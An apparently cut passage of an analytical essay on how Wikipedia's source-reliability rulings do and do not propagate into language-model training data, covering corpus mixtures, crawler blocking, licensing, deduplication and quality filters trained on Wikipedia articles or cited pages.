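Lin and colleagues suggest that the raters agree because the differences in quality are real. For Infowars, this is easily the best explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in the combined score. For example, if six raters all checked a story by asking whether major newspapers had confirmed it, all six would wrongly mark down a small outlet with a true exclusive.

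The six sets of ratings are also not fully independent of one another. One of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, another of the six, had already given low credibility ratings. A third combines lists from several other organisations. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* also pools other raters' lists, and at least one research team counts it among the lists that derive from Wikipedia's. Checking Wikipedia's statuses against such a score would partly mean comparing Wikipedia with itself.

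*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) makes what seems to be the only direct comparison between Wikipedia's statuses and an outside rater's. It found 272 of the 1,156 sources on Wikipedia's list in Media Bias/Fact Check's database and called the two sets of ratings "weakly aligned", without giving a correlation. The researchers also trained a program to predict reliability from how editors add and remove citations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 at predicting Wikipedia's own statuses and 0.61 at predicting Media Bias/Fact Check's. When it predicted that an outlet had low credibility, Media Bias/Fact Check agreed only 32% of the time.

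The weak match between Wikipedia's ratings and those of Media Bias/Fact Check is hard to interpret. It could mean that either side is wrong, or that they measure different things. Almost half the domains on the list were blacklisted, often for spam rather than inaccuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check is also not accepted by everyone as an authority, and Wikipedia's editors rate it generally unreliable.

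Research on the political leaning of Wikipedia's citations gives the critics more support. A study summarised by PsyPost found a moderate liberal tilt in the news outlets that Wikipedia cites. The February instalment of The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, notes that the tilt appeared across topics, though it was weaker in sport. The tilt remained when the researchers took Media Bias/Fact Check's reliability ratings into account. A preference among editors for reliable outlets, which the researchers had suspected was the cause, therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, at least as that site measures reliability. Some of the rest may reflect which outlets publish the most free, detailed reporting.

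Wikipedia's wording may also be politically slanted. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a conservative think tank's report that found a "mild to moderate" left-leaning bias in the sentiment of articles. AllSides found that the articles on Fox News and The Epoch Times include criticism in their first three paragraphs, while those on CNN and NBC do not. But negative wording isn't necessarily unfair, since an accurate article about an outlet with a worse record would contain more criticism.

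### How the losing side left

In a 2023 article in the American Political Science Review, the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson asks how Wikipedia's editors came to take such firm positions. Steinsson tracked the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism from 2001 to 2020, rating them on a five-step scale from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. Every article that changed moved towards debunking. The one on homeopathy, for instance, went from setting out what advocates and critics said to calling homeopathy pseudoscientific in its first line.

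The formal rule on neutrality changed little, but editors came to interpret it differently. Steinsson sorted editors into "anti-fringe" and "pro-fringe" camps and traced their disputes. Early rulings on climate change and pseudoscience mostly went against pro-fringe editors. Some of them broke the rules and were banned, others gave up, and the rest adapted. Each departure made it easier for the anti-fringe camp to win the next dispute. In Steinsson's account, editors could deprecate the Daily Mail in 2017 because many of those who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources had left. Editors deprecated another 38 sources in the next four years.

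The November 2023 instalment of The Signpost's *Recent research* finds Steinsson's evidence ample but raises two problems. Steinsson's definition of the pro-fringe camp includes support for conservatism as well as for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, with little justification, so the study can't show whether Wikipedia lost people who believed in homeopathy, people who voted Republican, or both. Steinsson also didn't release the classifications of individual editors, so others can't check them. The Signpost adds that older research found Wikipedia's articles on American politics drifting from left to right, mainly because of new articles.

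If Steinsson is right, both sides of the political dispute have a point. Homeopathy doesn't work, and an encyclopedia that says so plainly is more accurate than one that reports a debate. But the same process can entrench a mistake. On the Croatian Wikipedia, which has the same core rules, it led to articles that lent credence to pseudohistory. Once dissenters have left, a consensus is weaker evidence that the remaining editors are right, because fewer people would object if they were wrong.

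### Rating an outlet and rating a claim

Even a perfectly fair rating describes an outlet and not any particular story in it. Lin and colleagues point out that poor outlets often reprint accurate material from better ones, such as the Associated Press. The following made-up example shows how much this can matter. A newspaper publishes 1,000 factual claims in a week, and 850 of them also appear in reputable outlets:

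| Claims in the newspaper | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also reported by reputable outlets | 845 | 5 | 99% |
| Found only in this newspaper | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| All claims | 920 | 80 | 92% |

About 92% of this newspaper's claims are true, but if 99% of a reputable newspaper's claims are, this one makes eight times as many errors, and an encyclopedia has good reason to avoid it. Wikipedia's guidance that a claim found only in a deprecated source may well be false is correct here, because half of the newspaper's exclusives are false. Sanger's complaint also holds, because a ban would exclude 75 true stories that editors could not find elsewhere.

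The trade is probably good for Wikipedia's editors. They can cite another outlet for the 845 true claims that appear elsewhere, and they lose 75 true exclusives but avoid 75 false ones. But if a language model has learned to disbelieve whatever this newspaper prints, it will be wrong about 92% of the paper's claims when users ask whether they are true. It would do much better to be cautious only about the exclusives, but it doesn't learn to tell those from the paper's other claims when the whole outlet has a single label.

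## How site rules affect which text is collected for training

A source rating can change what a model learns in pretraining only if it changes the training text. Developers mostly start with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that an American nonprofit has offered to the public since about 2008. They add smaller collections of code, research papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia's articles are included, often more than once. OpenAI also once used links posted on Reddit to choose web pages. But neither Wikipedia's editors nor Reddit's users decide what Common Crawl collects, so deprecated outlets can still supply plenty of training text.

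### How often a model reads the encyclopedia

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and decide how many passes a model makes over each collection. If a model makes three passes over Wikipedia, it trains on every article three times.

Early developers repeated Wikipedia in their training data because they regarded it as high-quality text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on English Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but used less than half of its Common Crawl text. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, included Wikipedia three times. Meta trained its first LLaMA model (2023) on Wikipedia in 20 languages about two and a half times over.

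The best-documented recent models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit that publishes its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that Ai2's OLMo 2 models took their Wikipedia text from its Dolma corpus and were trained for between 1 and 1.5 passes over the whole mixture. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the pretraining text. The model was trained on 2.5 billion of the 3.7 billion tokens available from these two sources, or about two-thirds of a pass.

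Wikipedia's share fell largely because Wikipedia is small and training corpora have grown. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens. Wikipedia would have to supply 178 billion of them, or 48 passes over the same articles, to reach the 3% share it had for GPT-3. Ai2's researchers cite evidence that the benefit of repeating a document falls quickly after a few repetitions. They also prefer to save small, valuable sources for midtraining, a later and shorter stage, so the 0.04% figure may understate Wikipedia's part in the finished model.

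Other developers still repeat Wikipedia in their training data. The Common Pile, a 2025 corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, includes Wikipedia and its sister sites six times, according to Clayoquot and Bayer in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, lists a sampling weight of 8 for Wikipedia, compared with 4, 1 or 0 for most web text. These weights are relative, and based on the report's token counts, a weight of 8 works out to about 3.7 passes over Wikipedia during the whole of pretraining. The corpus also has two collections of English Wikipedia that probably overlap, so the model may have been trained on some articles more often than that.

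| Model or corpus | Encyclopedia's share of training text | Passes over the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | about 0.1% | 1 to 1.5 |
| Common Pile (2025) | 8.6% | 6 |
| Olmo 3 (2025), pretraining only | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | about 0.4% | about 3.7 |

Some developers don't add an encyclopedia as a separate source. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained without one, although Wikipedia pages could still reach it through the web crawl.

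Developers may give Wikipedia extra passes for reasons other than accuracy. The Common Pile gave the same six passes to 18 other sources, including chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, mostly because small models trained on those sources did well in tests. The LLM-jp team, which compared 13 mixtures on Japanese language tasks, gave patents and parliamentary minutes the same weight as Wikipedia.

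The companies behind the leading chatbots no longer publish figures like these. Vincent, who studies the value of training data, argues that we should assume every model is trained on Wikipedia unless there is strong reason to think otherwise. That seems sensible, but we still wouldn't know how much weight Wikipedia has. A Wikimedia Foundation executive wrote in 2023 that Wikipedia is "almost always the largest source" of training data. Clayoquot and Bayer point out that in the study behind that claim, Wikipedia ranked second in one corpus, with 0.19% of the tokens.

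The encyclopedia text may also be old. *SwaFlow*, a November 2026 paper whose models were trained on Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, labels the Wikipedia portion as coming from Dolma 1.7, which Ai2 released in 2024. Later edits, such as the removal of archive.today links in 2026, can't have affected this part of the corpus. A ruling can therefore take years to reach a model by this route, even if editors act on it immediately.

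Developers usually take only the articles, without the pages where editors discuss sources. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes how researchers then strip out the markup to leave text closer to ordinary prose. Footnotes are part of the markup, so the training text often includes a sentence without naming the newspaper that supports it. The Common Pile, however, also includes talk pages, where editors argue about articles and sometimes about the outlets they cite.

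### Pages chosen by Reddit links

OpenAI trained GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). BuzzStream, a marketing company, lists two open corpora built the same way, OpenWebText and OpenWebText2. An expanded version of WebText made up 22% of GPT-3's training mixture, more than seven times Wikipedia's share. Reddit's users probably influenced GPT-3's training text more than Wikipedia's editors did.

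A subreddit's ban on links to a newspaper probably has little effect on a corpus built from Reddit links, because OpenAI's rule didn't depend on which subreddit a link came from. If r/science removed a link to a dubious article, OpenAI could still collect the article if users elsewhere on Reddit upvoted it. Users of some subreddits also favored sources that others banned. For example, users of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, linked to untrustworthy news sites more than Reddit users in general did.

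OpenAI also listed the fifteen most common sites in WebText. They included the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and the Guardian, but also Blogspot, WordPress and Wikia (now Fandom). These last three host their users' own writing, and Wikipedia's editors rate them generally unreliable. OpenAI used upvotes to select pages, and people may upvote a page they like even if an encyclopedia shouldn't cite it.

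Some newer corpora include what Reddit users wrote, either alongside or instead of the pages they linked to. LLM-jp-4's corpus has 82 billion tokens of Reddit text, weighted the same as Wikipedia, so the model was trained on nearly ten times as much text from Reddit as from the two English Wikipedia collections combined.

### Deprecated outlets in the crawl

In April 2023, the Washington Post ranked the websites in C4, a corpus Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Google Patents came first and Wikipedia second. The New York Times was fourth, with 0.06% of the tokens, according to Gizmodo. The Los Angeles Times, the Guardian and HuffPost were also in the top ten.

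Deprecated outlets also ranked high. The Russian state broadcaster RT was 65th, Breitbart 159th, and VDARE, an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacists, 993rd. By comparison, the programmer Simon Willison found his well-known blog in 106,649th place (Willison, 2023).

Wikipedia's editors didn't deprecate RT until 2020, so its presence in the 2019 crawl behind C4 can't show what effect the ruling had. But they had deprecated Breitbart and VDARE in 2018, and both sites were still among the thousand largest in C4. This is clear evidence that deprecated outlets don't automatically disappear from training data. The rulings may still have had some effect, since nobody knows where the two sites would have ranked without them. A Common Crawl snapshot is also limited evidence about a finished model, because developers can filter it again before training.

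A developer could exclude deprecated outlets from training data by adding their domains to a blocklist. Blocklists are common, but they usually serve another purpose. Ai2 used one to remove spam and adult sites before training *Olmo 3*. *OPEN-1B* applied three filters of its own to public collections, for educational quality, software licences and empty documents. None of the three checks an outlet's reputation, though the educational filter may favour some outlets.

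Wikipedia's perennial sources list would also be awkward to use as a blocklist. A talk about Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes the list as lacking "machine-readability" and covering only a few hundred websites. Volunteers are building WikiSignals to provide reliability information from inside and outside Wikipedia on more than 70,000 sites. It is meant to help editors choose references, but if it succeeds, it will also make it much easier for developers to filter sites by reputation.

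### Publishers that block crawlers or sell their text

Whatever Wikipedia's editors think of them, publishers can affect the training mixture by using a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023. In 2024, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that about two-thirds of top-rated news sites were blocking AI crawlers, while most low-rated sites were not. If developers obey these requests, new crawls will lose more text from reputable outlets than from disreputable ones, whereas deprecation is meant to reduce the use of unreliable sources.

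When a publisher blocks a crawler, the pages already collected stay in the archive. Ai2 built Olmo 3's web collection from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, and earlier snapshots can include pages that the publisher would no longer let a crawler fetch. Blocking is therefore likely to reduce coverage of recent news most. A model's training data might include New York Times articles about the 2016 election but only other outlets' coverage of last year's events.

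Licensing can bring back outlets that site rules exclude. In May 2024, News Corp agreed to give OpenAI access to current and archived articles from its newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, which Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable, and The Sun, which they have deprecated. OpenAI can therefore get The Sun's articles without relying on Reddit, Wikipedia or Common Crawl, though the agreement doesn't prove that it has trained a model on them.

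Most newspapers reserve their rights, so a corpus limited to openly licensed text, such as the Common Pile, leaves out most of the press, reliable or not, but keeps Wikipedia. A model trained on it will get much of its knowledge of recent events from Wikipedia, with few newspaper reports to contradict it. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a court brief in which Wikimedia accepts training on copied pages as fair use but argues that chatbots fetching pages must obey the pages' licences.

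### What Wikimedia sells to AI companies

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service for companies that use its content in bulk. In January 2026, it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026). Partners can download whole editions of Wikipedia, request single articles or receive a continuous stream of edits. Anyone can download Wikipedia for free, so customers are mainly paying for speed, frequent updates and support. Partners don't necessarily train models on the data, since search engines and chatbots also use it to look things up.

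The feed does contain information about reliability. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists "credibility signals" for each version of an article, including the chance that editors will undo the latest edit, the need for more references, and the riskiness of the existing ones. The last signal shares the name "reference risk" with Baigutanova and colleagues' measure. Unlike that measure, it draws on factors such as how long citations to each domain tend to survive, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*.

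A ruling could affect this score even if no one enters the ruling by hand. If editors deprecate a newspaper and start removing its citations within weeks, the newspaper's survival figures fall, and articles that still cite it look riskier. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that how long a domain stays cited is among the best predictors of its reliability status. The method could fail for the Daily Mail, though, because its citations tend to last a long time.

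Wikimedia has considered passing on the ratings themselves. A 2023 proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Serialize the enwiki perennial sources list to create data on reference quality*, was still open in September 2025. An earlier draft suggested tags such as "banned" and "considered reliable", updated monthly. The database behind the reference risk score already has columns for each domain's status on the list, according to a Wikimedia Phabricator page, but the score may not depend on them.

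For now, a customer gets one reference risk score for the whole article. *Integrate reference-risk and reference-need scores to structured-data*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, specifies leaving out the details for individual references. An article with one bad source among fifty good ones could therefore have a low score, and the customer wouldn't know which sentence to distrust. With extra work, a customer could check the sources by writing a program to compare their web addresses, which the feed also includes, with the perennial sources list.

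Wikimedia Enterprise insists in *What are Credibility Signals* that the signals are not filters or rankings, but developers can use them that way. Developers may pay more attention to its simpler suggestion that model makers "upsample Wikipedia multiple times", which means training on its text extra times.

### An invented example

Extra passes can't always make up for the size of the web. Suppose that a bridge collapses and a deprecated newspaper blames sabotage. Another 199 websites repeat the story, making 200 pages in all. Wikipedia's article blames corrosion. The model makes one pass over the web pages and four over Wikipedia. The number of times it reads each explanation is the number of copies the developer keeps, multiplied by the number of passes:

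| What the developer does | Times the model reads "sabotage" | Times it reads "corrosion" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every page | 200 | 4 |
| Blocks the newspaper's domain | 199 | 4 |
| Removes near-copies, when 150 pages are nearly identical and 50 are in different words | 51 | 4 |
| Removes near-copies, when all 200 pages are nearly identical | 1 | 4 |

Blocking the newspaper has little effect, because other sites have already copied its story. Removing near-copies, a standard step in preparing training data, has a much larger effect. Ai2's researchers removed exact duplicates from Olmo 3's web pages, which cut the number of documents by 67%, and then removed near-copies, which cut the remainder by 23%. From each group of near-copies, they kept the page that Common Crawl had collected most recently, whichever site it came from. The copy kept of a deprecated newspaper's false story could therefore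 be one from a respectable site, and the copy kept of an accurate agency report could be the one from the deprecated newspaper.

Suppose that Wikipedia's article also blamed sabotage at first, citing the newspaper, and that editors corrected it after the deprecation. If the developer keeps every page, the correction changes the count from 204 readings of "sabotage" and none of "corrosion" to 200 and 4, which barely affects the balance. If all the web pages are near-copies and the developer keeps only one, the count changes from 5 and none to 1 and 4, so "corrosion" becomes the more common explanation.

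Judging by these counts, the effect of a correction to Wikipedia is probably easiest to find in articles on obscure subjects. A correction to an article on a minor politician or a small company may supply most of what the model reads about the subject, while a correction to an article on a famous event is outnumbered by thousands of differently worded pages. The counts alone don't determine what the model will learn, because it may not give every reading equal weight.

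## Quality filters that learn from encyclopedia pages and references

How often a claim appears in a model's training data also depends on which web pages pass the developer's quality filters, which often remove most of the pages collected. Several developers have trained their filters on examples of good writing that included Wikipedia articles or the pages those articles cite. These filters seem to carry over some of the Wikipedia editors' habits, such as citing news reports far more often than blogs, but there is little evidence that the filters can tell a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one.

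### How a filter scores a page

To build a classifier-based filter, a developer collects two sets of text. The positive examples are pages the developer considers good, and the negative examples are usually random web pages. The developer then trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, to distinguish the two sets. Many developers use fastText, which is fast enough to run on billions of pages. In its simplest form, it uses only the words on a page and ignores their order.

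The classifier gives each word a weight, which is above zero if the word is more typical of the positive examples and below zero if it is more typical of random pages. It then scores a new page in two steps:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word appears on the page, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. The logistic function then turns the total z into a score s between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to belong with the positive examples. The developer keeps pages that score above a cutoff.

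Take the invented bridge collapse again, and suppose that the cause really was corrosion. A deprecated newspaper blames sabotage, while an engineer's blog post correctly blames corrosion. The table scores both pages with made-up weights for five words:

| | Weight | Newspaper report | Engineer's blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "according" | +1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses of "minister" | +0.8 | 2 | 0 |
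| Uses of "investigation" | +0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses of "photos" | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses of "I" | −0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total z, with b = −2.0 | | 1.8 | −3.0 |
| Score s | | 0.86 | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.25, the developer keeps the newspaper's false report and drops the engineer's accurate one, because the filter scores only how closely the wording resembles the positive examples. Real filters have many more weights and usually adjust for page length, but most of them also use only the text.

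Some developers use a probabilistic rule instead of a fixed cutoff. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes drawing a random number for each page and keeping the page if the number exceeded 1 − s, where s is the page's score. Small numbers were much more likely than large ones, so low-scoring pages were much less likely to be kept. If the numbers come from a Pareto distribution with α = 9, the newspaper report has about a 30% chance of being kept and the blog post about one in 400.

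### Wikipedia's articles and the pages they cite

Some developers train quality filters using Wikipedia articles as positive examples. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, along with books and the Reddit-linked pages in WebText. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes Arabic filters whose training data also includes Wikipedia articles. A filter trained this way gives high scores to pages that sound like an encyclopedia. Deprecating a newspaper would hardly affect the filter, because editors can remove a citation without changing the article's prose.

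Other developers train their filters on the web pages that Wikipedia cites. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a classifier for its first LLaMA model to tell pages cited on Wikipedia from random pages. Meta discarded every Common Crawl page that the classifier didn't label as a reference. Common Crawl pages made up 67% of the model's training text.

Meta gave few further details, so the RedPajama project had to make its own choices in trying to reproduce LLaMA's training data. Weber, Fu and colleagues (*RedPajama*, 2024) extracted 38 million web addresses from a 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia and downloaded 300,000 of the pages. They trained a fastText classifier on single words and dropped Common Crawl pages that scored below 0.25, which left about as much Common Crawl text as LLaMA had.

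Even specialists can confuse filters trained on Wikipedia articles with filters trained on the pages those articles cite. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe LLaMA's filter as using Wikipedia for its high-quality examples, but Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites. The difference matters because a filter trained on cited pages is the most direct way for a citation rule to affect which pages outside Wikipedia are selected. If editors remove citations to the Daily Mail, a developer who later collects Wikipedia's references will have fewer Daily Mail pages among the positive examples.

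The effect is probably small, though. Baigutanova and colleagues found that less than 1% of citations went to deprecated or blacklisted sources throughout the 2010s. At that rate, a sample of 300,000 cited pages used as positive examples would lose fewer than 3,000 even if editors removed every such citation.

A formula that Nait Saada and colleagues use helps show how little removing one deprecated newspaper would change the scores. For a perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a page's score is p / (p + q), where p is how common such text is among the positive examples and q is how common it is among random pages. Suppose tabloid-style text is twice as common among cited pages as among random ones, which gives it a score of 2/3, or 0.67. If the newspaper supplied a tenth of the tabloid-style pages that Wikipedia cites, removing it would lower the score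 to 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. To push the score below RedPajama's cutoff of 0.25, editors would have to remove more than five-sixths of all the cited tabloid-style pages.

Editors' everyday choices about what to cite probably affect such a filter much more than their formal rulings. In Triedman and Mantzarlis's 2025 data, only about 16% of Wikipedia's citations went to sources rated either generally reliable or generally unreliable. Most of the positive examples would therefore come from sources with neither rating. Nobody appears to have tested this by training RedPajama's classifier on references from before and after a ruling and comparing how it scores the newspaper's pages.

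### Whether the scores track reliability

If a filter's scores tracked reliability, accurate news outlets would score higher than inaccurate ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) with a rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter. They trained it with books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit as positive examples, and random Common Crawl pages as negative examples. The filter sorted new text from the two sets with 92% accuracy.

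They then scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets it rated low. The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.085), though a large difference would have been significant in samples this big. By the standard formula for the test they used, the share of articles above any given score differed by at most about two percentage points. The ratings applied to whole outlets, so some articles from low-rated outlets were surely accurate. Even so, a filter that barely separates the two groups can't do much to keep unreliable news out of a training corpus.

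Subject and style made a much bigger difference. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. In a sample of opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than those about food, after the researchers adjusted for length and other features. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5 points.

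Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher on average. Each effect was modest: a doubling of local home values, for example, went with a one-point rise. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the advantages often occur together, so they can add up to a larger gap between a big school in a rich city and a small one in a poor rural county.

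In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a reference-trained filter, which Gururangan and colleagues hadn't tested earlier, and compared it with nine other filters, including an article-trained one. They gathered 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, sorted the sites into 50 topics, and scored a random page from each site. They then checked which topics did best when they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and which lost most when they removed the lowest-scoring 10%.

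| Positive examples | Topics most common in the top 10% (share of the topic's pages) | Topics most common in the bottom 10% (share of the topic's pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Research and universities (26%), film production (25%), music (21%) | Cleaning services (22%), homes (20%), insurance and care (16%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%), clubs (23%), music (23%) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewellery (20%), homes (19%) |

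If the reference-trained filter had treated topics neutrally, 10% of each topic's pages would have been in its top tenth. News sites had nearly three times that share. News wasn't among the top five topics under the article-trained filter. This makes sense, since Wikipedia's editors constantly cite news reports but don't write like reporters. The reference-trained filter also gave high scores to the websites of correspondents and mayors, and low scores to those of quilters and home inspectors. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality filters act like topic filters.

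Wikipedia's sourcing rules probably contribute to this pattern, because they favor published news reports over personal blogs. In that sense, a site's rules affect which genres of text a model is trained on. But a filter that gives high scores to news reports will tend to keep both the Guardian and the Daily Mail, since both publish news. Lucy and colleagues didn't compare reliable news sites with unreliable ones.

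A filter could still separate outlets indirectly, since each has its own style and subjects. In the Common Crawl Foundation study *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) used ten classifiers to score three million pages from about 530,000 hosts (roughly, websites). Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest. Three pages from a host were enough to predict the quality of its other pages moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53. A filter with no information about publishers can therefore drop most of one publisher's pages and keep most of another's.

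These differences between hosts needn't reflect accuracy. One widely used classifier gave English-language hosts a median score of 0.0005 and other hosts 0.29, a gap that clearly doesn't reflect trustworthiness. Ostendorff also proposes that crawlers score a few pages from each host and then collect more from the hosts that do well. If Common Crawl adopted this policy, it would collect fewer pages from outlets whose writing scored badly.

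### Why developers changed the examples

Developers mainly judge a filter by how well models perform on tests after training on the pages it keeps. By that standard, Wikipedia's articles aren't the best positive examples. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared fastText filters that differed only in their positive examples. They trained a model with about seven billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, on the top 10% of pages from each filter.

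| Positive examples | Average score on 22 tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| GPT-3-style mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia articles | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |

The Reddit explanations came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. Developers who use this filter therefore rely on Reddit users' votes, rather than Wikipedia's rules, to help decide what counts as good writing.

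The comparison didn't include pages that Wikipedia cites, but Weber and colleagues trained small models on data filtered partly with their reference classifier. Those models averaged 35.8% and 35.9% on a set of tests, while models trained on the same nine crawls with other filters averaged from 35.3% to 36.7%. The filters differed in several ways at once, so these results show no clear benefit from the reference classifier but don't rule one out.

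Changing the examples may also have reversed the advantage for news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a filter built with the same positive examples as Li and colleagues' best one. It suggests that the filter learned to rate news articles as low quality because they aren't written as questions and answers. If so, a developer who switches from Wikipedia's references to Reddit explanations will lose news from both good and bad newspapers.

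Nait Saada and colleagues question whether filters work by finding pages that resemble the positive examples. They trained models on web pages selected with several sets of examples. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' results on a science test, but it often made them worse at predicting the text of the positive examples. In another experiment, the researchers built a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on web pages filtered with the same set as positive examples reached 53.8%.

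Their explanation is that the filter also selects against typical web text, and that much of its value comes from removing bad pages. If that is right, including a few thousand tabloid articles in the positive examples should matter even less, because a false newspaper story is still fluent prose and has little in common with spam or a broken menu.

### Unreliable text in Wikipedia's style

Many newer filters learn from a language model's ratings. The developer asks a model to rate sample pages for educational value, usually from 0 to 5, and trains a small classifier to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training dataset, was filtered this way.

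These filters give higher scores to text in Wikipedia's style, even though their developers didn't choose Wikipedia as the positive example. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages for two related Nvidia filters rose by about 0.4.

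With a cutoff of 3, the rewriting moved between 5% and just over 7% of pages from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter. The paper gives the FineWeb-Edu figure as about 7% in its abstract and 6% in its results. With a stricter cutoff of 4, that figure was about 1%.

Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewrite can remove clutter and make a page more useful for learning. The researchers asked students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria the language model had used, and the students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests the model scored the pages too highly. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

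The rewriting isn't supposed to change a page's claims, so a false story could fail the filter as a cluttered news page but pass as an encyclopedia entry. Grokipedia's articles might also pass a filter that responds mainly to style, since many of them keep much of Wikipedia's wording, even though some cite sites such as InfoWars.

### How common reference-trained filters are now

Filters trained on references no longer seem to be the usual choice among developers who publish their methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one of the later examples, Meta's experiments with a fastText classifier that predicts whether Wikipedia would cite a text. Meta also tried classifiers trained on predictions from its earlier model, Llama 2. Meta doesn't say how much either kind contributed to the final training data.

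More recent projects mostly describe other methods. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines Li and colleagues' classifier with one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model rated as educational. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), developers now choose positive examples mainly by language-model scoring or by hand. Ostendorff's October 2026 overview of common filters doesn't describe any as trained on Wikipedia's references. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish these details, so some may still use such a filter.

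Filtering decisions can also last for years because developers reuse one another's datasets. SlimPajama, for instance, is a cleaned-up version of RedPajama's first release, so its makers started from Common Crawl pages that the 2023 reference classifier had already selected. RedPajama's second release keeps the unfiltered pages and supplies classifier scores that developers can use or ignore.

Using language models to rate pages could create a new way for judgments about sources to pass from one model to the next. If a model has learned to associate a newspaper with unreliability, it might give the paper's articles lower ratings, and a filter trained on those ratings could pass that judgment on. This is still only a possibility. The FineWeb-Edu ratings are meant to measure educational value, not reliability, and a model given only an article's text may be unable to identify the newspaper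 that published it.

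## Training experiments on source trust, warnings and small edits

After a page passes a developer's filters, its source or a warning at the top may still affect how much a model learns from it. Researchers have tested this by writing or labelling training text and checking what a model learns from it. They have found that a model can learn more from a source whose earlier statements were consistent with the rest of the model's training text, and that a warning often fails to stop a model from learning a false claim. But no experiment has used a reference site's actual ruling on a newspaper, and most fine-tuned an existing model on a small, artificial dataset.

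### Random tags as sources

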